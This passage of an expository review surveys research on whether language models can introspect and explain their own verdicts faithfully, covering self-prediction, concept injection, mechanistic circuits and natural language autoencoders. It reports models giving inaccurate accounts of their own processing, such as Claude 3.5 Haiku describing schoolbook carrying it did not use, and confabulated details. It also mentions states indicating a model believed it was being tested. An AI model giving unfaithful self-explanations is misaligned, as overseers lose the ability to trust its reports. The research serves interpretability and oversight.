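Both models have the advantage in the first two rows when predicting themselves, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More training did not close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2 percent. Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from a Claude model. Without any new training in self-prediction, GPT-4o predicted its new behaviour with 35.4 percent accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7 percent.

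Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may succeed by simulating itself, working out its answer internally and then reading off the second character. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as a film review. It would also limit what the result shows about explanations. A shopper who imagines the row of stockings might correctly predict that she would take the pair on the right, but mistakenly believe she would choose it for its weave. The third row of the table is closest to the engineer's problem because it concerns what influences a verdict, and there the models had no advantage in predicting themselves.

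Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, raise a further objection. Every model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model, so it may predict itself better without having any special access. A fairer observer would be a near twin. They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference directly from the probabilities it gave them:

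preference = ln(probability of sentence 1) − ln(probability of sentence 2)

Song and colleagues also asked each model in words which sentence was better. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a twin that differs only in the random numbers its training started from. They found no such advantage, either in this test or when they repeated it with next-word predictions, including in strings of random words where no answer was correct.

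Song and colleagues' result is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues than it may seem, because Song's models were not trained to report on themselves, and Binder's models were also poor at it before training. The correlations between stated and measured preferences for grammar never exceeded 0.25, so any advantage would have been hard to detect. But Binder and colleagues did not compare their models with nearly identical ones, so the objection still applies to their result. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* suggests reconciling the two studies by accepting that models do predict themselves better, because they can draw on their own learned concepts. On this reading, the results neither show nor rule out that models are explicitly aware of how they process anything.

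### Observers who explain verdicts

Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help a reader predict a model's other verdicts. They also tested whether it matters which model wrote the explanation, by replacing each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same verdict. The self-explanations helped more in all five families, but only slightly. With the replacements, the gain fell most for GPT-5 models, from 35.9 to 31.7 percent, and least for Gemma 3 models, from 35.0 to 33.2 percent. Explanations by other models therefore provided roughly 90 percent of the benefit.

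Mayne and colleagues attribute the remainder to privileged self-knowledge. Part of it may come from the reasoning that most of these models write before answering, although the Gemma models write none and still had a small advantage. Song's objection applies here too. A model from another family may reach the same verdict by different criteria, and its explanation may describe those criteria. An explanation from a nearly identical model might have helped just as much as the model's own.

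A more direct test found no advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected surprising behaviour from real conversations and edited the prompts to find the causes. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. They then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict whether such edits would change their own responses, and trained each on the same kind of data to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

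*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), by contrast, reports that models explained themselves better than other models could, even more capable ones. It tested three kinds of question about models' internal workings, including the effect of removing part of the input. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, reply that such results follow from how models are built. A model already works in its own internal format, while another model has to learn to translate it. This would give the model a real advantage without requiring it to monitor itself.

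### Preferences that nobody could guess

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adapted the human experiment on weights. The researchers invented 100 decision-makers, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat and Thor shopping for a refrigerator, and gave each one random weights for five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character without showing the models the weights.

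The researchers then measured the weights that the models used in new choices, and asked in separate conversations how heavily the models weighed each attribute. The models could not look back at their choices, because none were in the context, but their reports still correlated 0.54 (GPT-4o) and 0.50 (GPT-4o-mini) with the weights they used. The correlations for the original models, which had not learned the preferences, were only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense was almost no help in guessing the weights.

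Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlations for choices by characters whose preferences the researchers had never instilled, such as Jean Valjean's choice of cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Those figures are harder to interpret, because an outsider might also guess what Jean Valjean would want.

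An untrained model is a good observer for ruling out common sense, but it has seen none of the choices. Singh and colleagues point out that an observer who could ask the trained model to make choices could estimate the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them.

### An outsider with the same budget

*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* turns this point into a stricter definition of introspection. A model introspects only if its way of learning about an internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Outperforming one observer who guessed badly is not enough.

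The definition excludes a case that Comşa and Shanahan accepted, in which a model infers its temperature from its own text. In the experiments behind this stricter definition, four models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" when asked for a "crazy" sentence and "low" when asked for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did, and neither set of judgments was better than guessing.

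The instilled preferences are a harder case. Plunkett and colleagues averaged ten reports for each character, so an outsider with about the same budget could ask the model to make ten choices. For each choice, the outsider subtracts the rejected option's attributes from those of the chosen one, then adds up the results to estimate the weights. If the model always picks the option with the higher value, and the differences between options are independent and follow a bell curve, the estimates should correlate with the true weights by roughly:

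√(2n ÷ (2(n − 1) + πd))

Here n is the number of choices and d is the number of attributes. For ten choices and five attributes, the result is 0.77. With three choices, it is 0.55. Real choices are less consistent, so the outsider would do somewhat worse. Still, the first reports, at 0.54 and 0.50, would probably fail the stricter test, and the reports after training would do about as well as the outsider.

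The definition is more useful for deciding whether to ask a model about itself or study it from outside than for describing the model. If someone invented a way to estimate the weights with less computation, a model could stop counting as introspective without any change in how it worked.

### Retrieving a fact about oneself

Even a report more accurate than any outside observer's may not come from the process that produced the verdict. Training a model on Macbeth's choices could make it choose high ceilings for him and, separately, store the fact that he likes them. When asked how much weight it gives each feature, the model may retrieve the stored fact without using the process that makes the choices, so its report would be faithful but not grounded.

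Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Singh and colleagues treat it as an open problem for what they consider the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. Morris and Plunkett (2025) named it causal bypassing in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. It occurs when the experimenter's intervention produces both an internal state and an accurate report of it, but the report does not depend on the state. In Binder's experiment, the model's predictions followed its changed behaviour, which is some evidence against a fixed stored fact. But the training that changed the behaviour may also have changed what the model stored about itself.

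Someone who has long believed that she hates small homes can likewise report giving size a heavy weight without remembering any of her 100 choices. Morris and colleagues suggest testing for this with subtle visual cues that alter how people weigh attributes. If people could report the change, a long-held belief about themselves would not explain their reports.

The difference matters most for a single verdict. Suppose the engineer's model usually gives accuracy the most weight and has stored that fact. It would report its weights well on average, but it would also cite accuracy when two replies were equally accurate and their order had decided the verdict. To find out whether a report depends on the process that produced the verdict, researchers have to change that process directly and see whether the report changes too. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later did this with instilled preferences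 by intervening inside the models.

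## Checking a model's report against its internal states

Psychologists can swap a photograph or rearrange a row of stockings, but they can influence a participant's mind only through what the participant sees or hears. Ferrara (2026) points out in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that an experimenter cannot set a particular representation in a person's brain and then ask about it. Researchers with access to a language model's internals can read its activations, change them, and compare the model's report with the change.

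### How a model adds and how it says it adds

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other found its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Combining the two results gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

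That is the method schools teach. The model's training text describes it many times but never describes the model's own arithmetic, so the explanation fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory of shared causal beliefs. The error would be hard to detect from the model's sum alone, because both methods give 95. The explanation was wrong as an account of what the model did, though the model might have treated the question as a request for a good method, as Bortolotti's shopper Swati treated hers as a request for a good reason.

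An account of a model's internal states also needs checking. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss another example from the same research. The model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a representation of Texas became active before it answered "Austin". To test whether this representation affected the answer, the researchers replaced it with one for California. The model then answered "Sacramento".

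Šekrst and Geld note that this method is weakened because the researchers found the representations in a simpler replacement trained to imitate the model, and even a good imitation may work differently inside. But the changed answer came from the original model, so the test depended only partly on the replacement.

### Planting an idea and asking about it

In the addition example, the researchers had to discover what the model was doing before they could judge its report. Concept injection avoids this, because the experimenter decides what the internal state will be. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey used it to test whether Claude models could detect a planted idea:

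1. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted its average activations for other words. What remained was a pattern for bread.
2. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model read the question and answered, Lindsey added the pattern at one layer.
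4. In control trials, Lindsey asked the same question and added nothing.

The third step is a simple sum:

new activations = old activations + strength × pattern

A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer in which it first said that it had noticed something and then named the right concept. The order matters because the planted pattern makes the model more likely to write "bread" even if it has noticed nothing. It could then infer what had happened from its own answer, as any reader could.

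Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining injection, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the planted idea.

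The model usually failed to report weak patterns, and strong ones dominated its answer. In one reply with "ocean" planted, it denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. With "amphitheaters" planted at a late layer, it began to deny having an injected thought, accidentally wrote the word, and then withdrew the denial.

Successful reports may also be partly confabulated. When Lindsey planted the concept "constellations" in Opus 4.1's internal states, the model named the concept and described Orion and the Big Dipper "appearing vividly" in its processing. Lindsey could check whether the model had detected and correctly named the concept, but not whether anything had appeared vividly, and that detail may be an embellishment.

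Lindsey also requires an introspective model to recognise something about its internal state, so an accurate report caused by that state is not enough. Suppose a planted pattern makes a model inclined to write "love". Asked what it is thinking about, the model might write "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because of that inclination. The answer would be accurate and caused by the internal state, but the model need not have recognised anything about that state. Lindsey therefore asked whether a thought had been injected, because an inclination to write "love" would not by itself produce the answer. Correct answers are indirect evidence of recognition, and Lindsey does not claim to have found the recognition itself inside the model.

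### When injection makes a model say yes

Adding a pattern to a small model's internal states pushes it towards answering yes, even to unrelated questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared the question about injected thoughts with questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, injection pushed the answers to both kinds of question towards yes by almost exactly the same amount (a correlation of 0.999), so a yes from those models is not evidence that they detected the injected pattern.

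Larger models do better on this control. In Opus 4.1, injection did not increase the rate of yes answers to unrelated questions. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) also found little general bias toward answering yes in two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B.

Lederman and Mahowald then asked questions that more closely resembled the one about injected thoughts. At one layer and strength, Qwen said it detected a feeling of having hands 29 percent of the time, and in 16 percent of coherent answers it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that thoughts had been injected into another model as into itself, so they relied on the layers where it said this less often about the other model. At those layers, Qwen still reported injected thoughts of its own more often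 than it made any of the false claims. A bias towards answering yes therefore explains some of the apparent detections in large models, but probably not all.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh and colleagues argue that even a real ability to detect injections would not be enough. In their view, the report must require privileged access, meaning that nobody could produce it from the input text alone, and it must come from a representation of the model's own representations, such as "my normal state has been changed". They imagine a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a program could detect interventions reliably without representing anything about itself.

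They first applied the conditions to experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues had shown Llama-3.1-8B short descriptions of behaviour, such as telling a crying baby that you hate her. A simple classifier had labelled each description according to the activations it produced in the model. The model had to learn the labels from examples and predict them for new sentences. It did well, which seemed to require access to its activations.

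But the classifier had learned to separate wrong acts from innocent ones, so the model could succeed by judging the acts. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before training the classifier, its sorting no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label. In a second version, the labels came from the main way the activations varied. Classifiers that saw only the initial representations of the words, before the model had processed them, matched the model's accuracy.

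In another experiment, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured how strongly a model's internal states favoured a fact it had learned and a false claim in its context, such as that Rome is the capital of France. The model had to predict which of three levels each measurement fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46 percent of the time for the fact and 54 percent for the false claim. Singh and colleagues' classifiers scored 50 and 55 percent when given only the equivalents of "France" and "Rome" in each example.

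These results remove the evidence for privileged access in both experiments, but they don't show that the models lack it. A model might have access to its activations and still fail to learn an arbitrary sorting from a limited number of examples. It might also match an outsider's score by using a different method.

Concept injection meets the first condition, because the text is the same whether or not the experimenter injects a concept. Singh and colleagues doubt that it meets the second. In Lindsey's design, every injection also makes the model's state unusual, so a model that could detect only that its state was unusual would give the same answers as one that could detect tampering. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations alone and used a prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related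 to that concept.

When they could answer only "injected" or "not injected", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often classed these prompts as injections. This is weak evidence against them, since the prompt had put them in an unusual state that neither option described. A fairer version added a third option for manipulation through the text. On that version, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose tampering with its activations, while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened.

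The models evidently could not identify where a disturbance came from. As Singh and colleagues accept, this does not rule out self-monitoring, because a system could represent its own state correctly without representing the cause, much as a person may notice an intrusive thought without knowing what prompted it. They conclude that success in Lindsey's test does not establish self-monitoring, and their results support that. They could not repeat the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may be better at identifying the source of a disturbance.

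### Noticing something without knowing what

Lindsey counted a trial as a success only when the model both detected an injection and named the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald measured detection and naming separately, using 821 concepts. Qwen claimed to detect an injection in 4 to 54 percent of usable responses, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14 percent. Llama's highest rates were 32 percent for detection and 13 percent for naming. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

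Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and in 3,542 of those cases it said "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21 percent. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the planted concepts. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then fill in the content with whatever comes most readily. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

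Two further experiments support the separation. Replacing the model's "Ok" before the question with the concept itself, such as "Bread", raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. Stopping the injection just before Qwen began to answer made it name the concept far less often. This suggests that many of the correct names came from the injected pattern making the model more likely to say the word, rather than from the model recognising it.

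However, the wrong guesses of "apple" are evidence only about trials in which the model failed to name the planted idea. A model might read the idea's content in some trials and guess in others, and a study of its wrong guesses would miss the trials in which it succeeded.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, provide evidence that models keep some of the content. They planted a concept while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the first turn of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it in the second turn. The first turn's wording was fixed in advance, so the model could not infer the concept from odd output and could draw only on its stored activations.

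When asked directly whether anything had happened, the model almost always said no. The probability of a "yes" answer was 0.3 percent with an injection and 0.2 percent without one. When the researchers first gave the model a text explaining how a model might access its earlier activations, the probability rose to 39.9 percent with an injection and 0.8 percent without one.

They also asked the model which of nine concepts they had planted. Under the most favourable prompt, the model's internal predictions near the last layer identified "programming" almost every time, "death" 89 percent of the time and "truth" 86 percent, but never "cats" or "bread". Choosing from a list is easier than naming a concept unaided, because the list rules out answers such as "apple". The signal was also stronger in these internal predictions than in the model's final output.

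Given this result, it is hard to argue that the content is always lost, but the effect of the prompt is puzzling. A false description of the mechanism worked about as well as an accurate one, which should not have happened if understanding the mechanism were what helped. When the question was vaguely worded, meaningless filler text gave the highest accuracy, 84 percent. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory text lowered accuracy from 75 to 38 percent, which is worse than guessing. Injection also shifted answers to some questions that commonly confuse people, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 26 percentage points, but it hardly affected factual questions with clear answers.

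### How the detection works

Researchers can test whether detection is more than a push towards "Yes" by tracing it through the model. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in Gemma 3 27B. They found components, which they call gates, that normally promote the answer "No". A planted pattern activates a very large number of other components, each sensitive to particular kinds of disturbance. These suppress the gates, so the model can answer "Yes".

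To test this account, Macar and colleagues planted a pattern but reset the gates to their values when no pattern is planted. Detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. They also made the model begin its answer by saying it had detected a thought, so it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates then reduced correct naming much less, from 57.7 to 46.2 percent. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's finding that detecting and naming rely largely on different mechanisms.

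If moving the activations one way simply pushed the model towards yes, moving them the opposite way should push it towards no. For pairs of concepts that the model detected well, Macar and colleagues subtracted one concept's pattern from the other's and tried the result in both directions. In 23 percent of the pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

The ability to detect injections seems to come from a late stage of training. Before it, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Such training can also suppress the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction that makes Gemma refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarm rate from 0 to 7.3 percent. Models that learn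 to deny having thoughts may therefore report fewer injections than they could.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, gave three models a prompt with ten labelled words and planted a pattern at one of the words or at none. They then asked for the label of the affected word, or "none", rather than a yes-or-no answer. A push towards answering yes cannot help a model choose among ten labels. They scored only the first word of the answer, so the model could not use its own earlier text as a clue.

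Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" mainly affected whether the model reported any position, while one or two "router heads" in a later layer mainly affected which position it reported. To separate the two roles, they took a run without an injection and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one word, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The table shows averages over six ways of labelling the words.

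| | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the right word after an injection (chance: 10%) | 54% | 44% | 66% |
| Answered "none" when there was no injection | 89% | 63% | 88% |
| With mixed outputs, named the word from the gate heads' run | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| With mixed outputs, named the word from the router heads' run | 38% | 38% | 40% |

These accuracies are for concepts the researchers picked because the models located them well. The figures for "none" come from only 30 prompts for each way of labelling. When the digits were in random order, Llama wrongly named a word in 26 of the 30.

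Random patterns of the same size left the models below chance, so the size of the disturbance was not enough by itself. When Zou and colleagues wrote the concept into the list as an ordinary word without planting anything, the models seldom picked it out. This is some evidence against Singh and colleagues' suggestion that models confuse tampering with odd input, though one unexpected word in a list is much less odd than an instruction to be obsessed with something.

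Zou and colleagues consider a model to be introspecting when it detects an anomaly in its own activations, provided that its report depends on the change through an internal route and doesn't merely translate it into words. That is reasonable under Lindsey's definition. Under Singh and colleagues' definition, the circuits are not enough to show introspection, because a mechanism for noticing strange text could have the same structure. It would help to know whether the gates respond the same way to a prompt that makes a model obsessive.

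### Models whose answers reveal nothing

Ferrara's masked introspection benchmark produced a much more negative result. A model works on questions from ordinary tests while something inside it is changed, and is then asked whether its computation changed. Sham runs use the same questions without the change, so a model that always reports a change scores no better than chance.

Ferrara tested eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their reports scored about 0.5007. Ferrara also tested how large an effect the study could have missed, and put the limit at 0.0015 on the same scale. For these interventions and questions, this is strong evidence that the models have no useful reporting ability, rather than just a failure to find one.

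A simple classifier that read the models' activations could nevertheless tell altered runs from sham runs, with 95.8 percent accuracy in one model and 75 percent in another. A model trained to report this kind of change correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, in a test using changes that were not in its training data. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the words.

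The form of the question may be part of the problem. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which guarantees a score of 0.5, but its stated confidence scored 0.647. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues similarly found strong signals of detection in late layers that faded just before the output. Zou and colleagues' models, in the same size range as Ferrara's, located planted concepts far better than chance, but they had more help, with selected concepts, a tuned strength and a list of labels to choose from. So small models can report some internal changes under favourable conditions, but their ordinary answer to "did anything change?" is unreliable.

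### Whether choices and reports share a cause

Atkinson and colleagues studied reports about choices, using Plunkett and colleagues' set-up of fictitious characters with random preferences. This came closer to the engineer's problem than testing whether a model can detect a planted idea, which does not require the model to explain a verdict.

Qwen3-32B was trained on choices by 100 characters and never on reports. It learned to follow the intended preferences before it could accurately report how it chose. After 1,000 steps, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. By 3,000 steps, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

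To find what had changed, the researchers removed the effects of training from one group of layers after another. In the later version of the model, the learned preferences were about five or six layers earlier. They then tested whether the location mattered, using a smaller, 40-layer model that normally reported its preferences badly. Its reports became much more faithful when training could change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, but did not improve when training could change only later layers.

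Perhaps a model can report information only if it is available early enough for the parts that put things into words to use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) also found that location matters. According to the summary in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), it found reportable representations in a band of intermediate layers.

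A faithful report would not be grounded if it came from a separately stored fact, as it might. Atkinson and colleagues therefore tested whether choosing and reporting used the same parts of the model. They made 32 pairs of models, each with one model built on the early version of Qwen and one on the late version. Both models in a pair learned the same new character's preferences through a small set of added weights. Both chose well, but only the one built on the late version reported its preferences faithfully.

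Switching off each part in turn and seeing how the output changes would be the most direct way to find out which parts matter, but it takes too long when there are very many parts. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researchers set the added weights to seven levels between off and fully on. At each level, they calculated how much a small change in each part would alter the output, and they used the results to give every part an importance score. They did this once for choosing and once for reporting.

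They compared the two lists of scores with a measure that is 1 when the scores have the same proportions and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose a model has three parts, with scores of 4, 1 and 0 for choosing. The similarity is 0.94 if the parts' scores for reporting are 3, 2 and 0, but 0.06 if those scores are 0, 1 and 4.

In the real models, the average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful ones and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). In the faithful models, the parts that mattered most for both tasks were in layer 38. In the unfaithful models, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

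Importance scores are only estimates, so the researchers also switched on just the parts that scored highest for one task and ran the other task. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the unfaithful ones to recover the same share of their normal behaviour. This is good evidence that what the faithful models had learned about choosing also shaped their reports.

The test is much less useful for judging a single model. The similarity scores varied widely. If they followed a bell curve in each group, a randomly chosen faithful model would outscore a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82 percent of the time. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that when a faithful model scores low, its reports may be accurate but ungrounded.

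The 32 pairs are also not fully independent, because every faithful model began from the same late version of Qwen and every unfaithful one from the same early version. Something else that changed between those versions could have raised the similarity. The researchers ran a better check by comparing characters within the early version. Similarity was slightly higher for the characters whose preferences the model reported more faithfully, but the correlation was only 0.197, which accounts for about 4 percent of the variation.

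Not all of this pattern carries over to other models. Gemma 4 31B could also learn to report faithfully, and its preferences then appeared in earlier layers, but there was no long delay between its choices improving and its reports improving. Every experiment used preferences that add up the contributions of five features, and the researchers changed only small sets of added weights.

Real verdicts depend on far more than this, including influences that are not stable preferences, such as the order of the two replies about bread. When the order decides the verdict, the engineer would have to test whether the explanation also depends on the internal states that represent the order to find out whether it is grounded.

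### Turning activations into sentences

Instead of asking a model to describe its state, researchers can train another system to describe the state for it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which Šekrst and Geld examine in detail. The method uses two altered copies of the model. One turns a set of activations into a short English description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards both for making the rebuilt activations resemble the originals:

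share recovered = 1 − (error of the rebuilt activations ÷ error of always guessing the average)

For three Claude models, the share was about 0.6 to 0.8. Šekrst and Geld accept that a description with a high score must contain enough information to identify the state, but argue that it need not correctly describe what the state does. They imagine a description such as "this state responds to words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news". If the mention of "sorry" is enough to rebuild the activations, the score would be the same even if the claim about softening bad news were false or absent.

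Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own tests support part of this. Deleting a true claim about the input text from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim on a related subject worsened it more than deleting one on an unrelated subject, so the score partly rewards claims for being close to the truth, even when they are false. The share of invented details did not fall during training. These tests covered only claims about the text, and claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check.

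The descriptions can still suggest what to test. In one case, Claude was about to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, and the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time. This showed that the state influenced the rhyme, which a good reconstruction score alone could not have shown.

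Šekrst and Geld warn that such an experiment may still not settle what the state means. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions stating that a model believed it was being tested. As expected, these became more common when they made the prompts less realistic and less common when they made them more realistic. But a state that represented only that the text looked artificial would have changed in the same way.

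The same ambiguity would arise with the two replies about bread. Suppose a description of the activations just before the verdict includes the claim that the model finds the short reply more accurate. The engineer could edit the description to favour the long reply and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, the state affects the verdict, but it might represent accuracy or only which reply came first. To find out which, the engineer would have to add factual errors to the replies, reverse their order, and see how the state changes. If the state changes only with the order, it is not a judgment of accuracy, even if it is described as one. If it responds to errors but also favours whichever reply comes first, the model resembles Bortolotti's shopper Sylvia, who was honestly mistaken.

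## Where the comparison between people and models holds and fails

Most people who use a language model can't inspect its activations. They have to decide how far to trust an explanation from its text alone, and the research on people gives them a reason for caution:

1. People who explain their judgments often rely on shared beliefs about causes, without having observed what caused the judgment.
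2. Language models learn to explain from text that people wrote, which is full of such explanations.
3. Later training rewards explanations that human raters find convincing.
4. A model could therefore write a convincing explanation whether or not it draws on what produced the verdict.
5. So readers should treat a model's self-explanation as an inference until someone has tested it.

### Objections to the argument

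The claim that people often explain their own choices wrongly is the easiest to challenge, since Morris and colleagues' participants described their own choices much better than observers did. One reply is that people do worst at reporting influences such as order and position, which also sway LLM judges. But models' explanations would need testing even if people always explained themselves correctly, because a model that learns from people's explanations learns about people rather than about itself. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the 1 matched how people add on paper but not how the model computed the sum.

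A model might learn from people how to word explanations and still take the content from its own processing. GPT-4o can't have learned from anyone else's explanation how much it valued high ceilings when choosing for Macbeth, yet it reported such random preferences much better than chance. So models' reports about themselves can contain more than what they learned from people, but Qwen3-32B's inaccurate early reports show that this isn't guaranteed.

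Rewarding explanations that convince raters plausibly also rewards true ones when raters are good judges and can check what they read, for example by looking up a cited fact. But raters can't see what produced the verdict, so they can't favour a faithful explanation over an unfaithful one that is equally convincing. Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" (elegant and simple) and "likely" (probably true) explanations, and argues that models' training favours the lovely ones. This is an inference from how the training works, and nobody has measured the size of the effect. Developers can also reward faithfulness more directly, as Hase and Potts did, though the improvement was mostly limited to the cues they trained on.

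*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* raises the broader objection that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. If employers accept a manager's untested reasons for hiring someone, demanding tests of a model's reasons may seem unfair.

But psychologists also treat people's explanations as data whose value depends on how they were obtained. Testing a model is also much easier, because an engineer can reverse the order of two replies in seconds, while nobody can make a manager forget an applicant and start again. A higher standard is reasonable where it is easier to meet. The objection is right, though, that an unfaithful explanation is not by itself a reason to prefer a person's verdict to a model's.

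### What a test would have to show

In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) argues that researchers confuse predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it, and explaining it. Suppose a model correctly predicts which gambles people will accept and writes that they are trying to avoid losses. Its predictions show that it has learned patterns in people's choices, and its rationale shows that it knows some psychology. But a system could do both equally well with one part that predicts the choice and a separate part that reads the prediction and makes up a reason. So neither the predictions nor the rationale shows that the model has identified why people chose as they did.

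To earn credit for an explanation, Wang argues, researchers should do four things:

- say exactly what the explanation is supposed to be right about
- find evidence that a mere storyteller could not match
- choose a test that suits the particular claim
- limit the conclusion to the people and tasks they tested

For the gambles, they could describe the same outcomes as gains instead of losses and see whether people's choices change as the explanation implies.

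Wang discusses models that explain human decisions, where an explanation could be faithful to the model's own computation and still be wrong about the person. A model's own verdicts are easier to study, because researchers can rerun and alter the system that produced them. But invented explanations are just as much of a problem. In Mayne and colleagues' experiment, explanations by other models helped readers about 90 percent as much as self-explanations did. By Wang's standard, at most the remaining 10 percent of the benefit is evidence that the models drew on the process behind their own verdicts.

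Wang sets no numerical threshold, because different decisions need different tests. Two researchers could therefore apply the standard to the same result and disagree about whether the model had explained anything.

### How people and models differ as subjects

Methods developed for people need changes before they will work on models. The table shows the main differences.

| | People | Language models | Consequence for a test |
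|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating a choice | They remember the first attempt | Every run can start from the same text | Researchers can estimate how often a cue decides a single model's verdict on a single case |
| Record of the choice | Usually only memory | Usually a transcript | A model's correct report may come from rereading |
| Internal states | Researchers can't plant a specific thought and ask about it | Researchers can read and change activations | Researchers can check whether a model's report depends on a particular state |
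| Effect of having explained | It can last for weeks | It ends with the conversation, unless someone saves the text or retrains the model | Follow-up tests a week later make sense only for people |
| Pressure to go along | Politeness, or trust in the experimenter | A trained habit of agreeing with users | Both can accept a false claim that they could have rejected |

Politeness in people and trained agreement in models both make the subject look more easily fooled than it is. Asking a polite participant an open question afterwards may be enough to correct for this, but with a model the engineer should vary what the user seems to want and measure how much the answers change to match. Training can also make models deny things, as it apparently did with Gemma and planted ideas.

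Results about people also stay relevant for longer than results about models. A developer can change a model without changing its name, so an old result may no longer apply to the current version.

### Whether "confabulation" is the right word

*Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping* (Strijbos and de Bruin, 2015) starts from a definition of confabulation by Max Coltheart and a colleague, in which a person lacks access to the answer, answers anyway, and doesn't intend to deceive.

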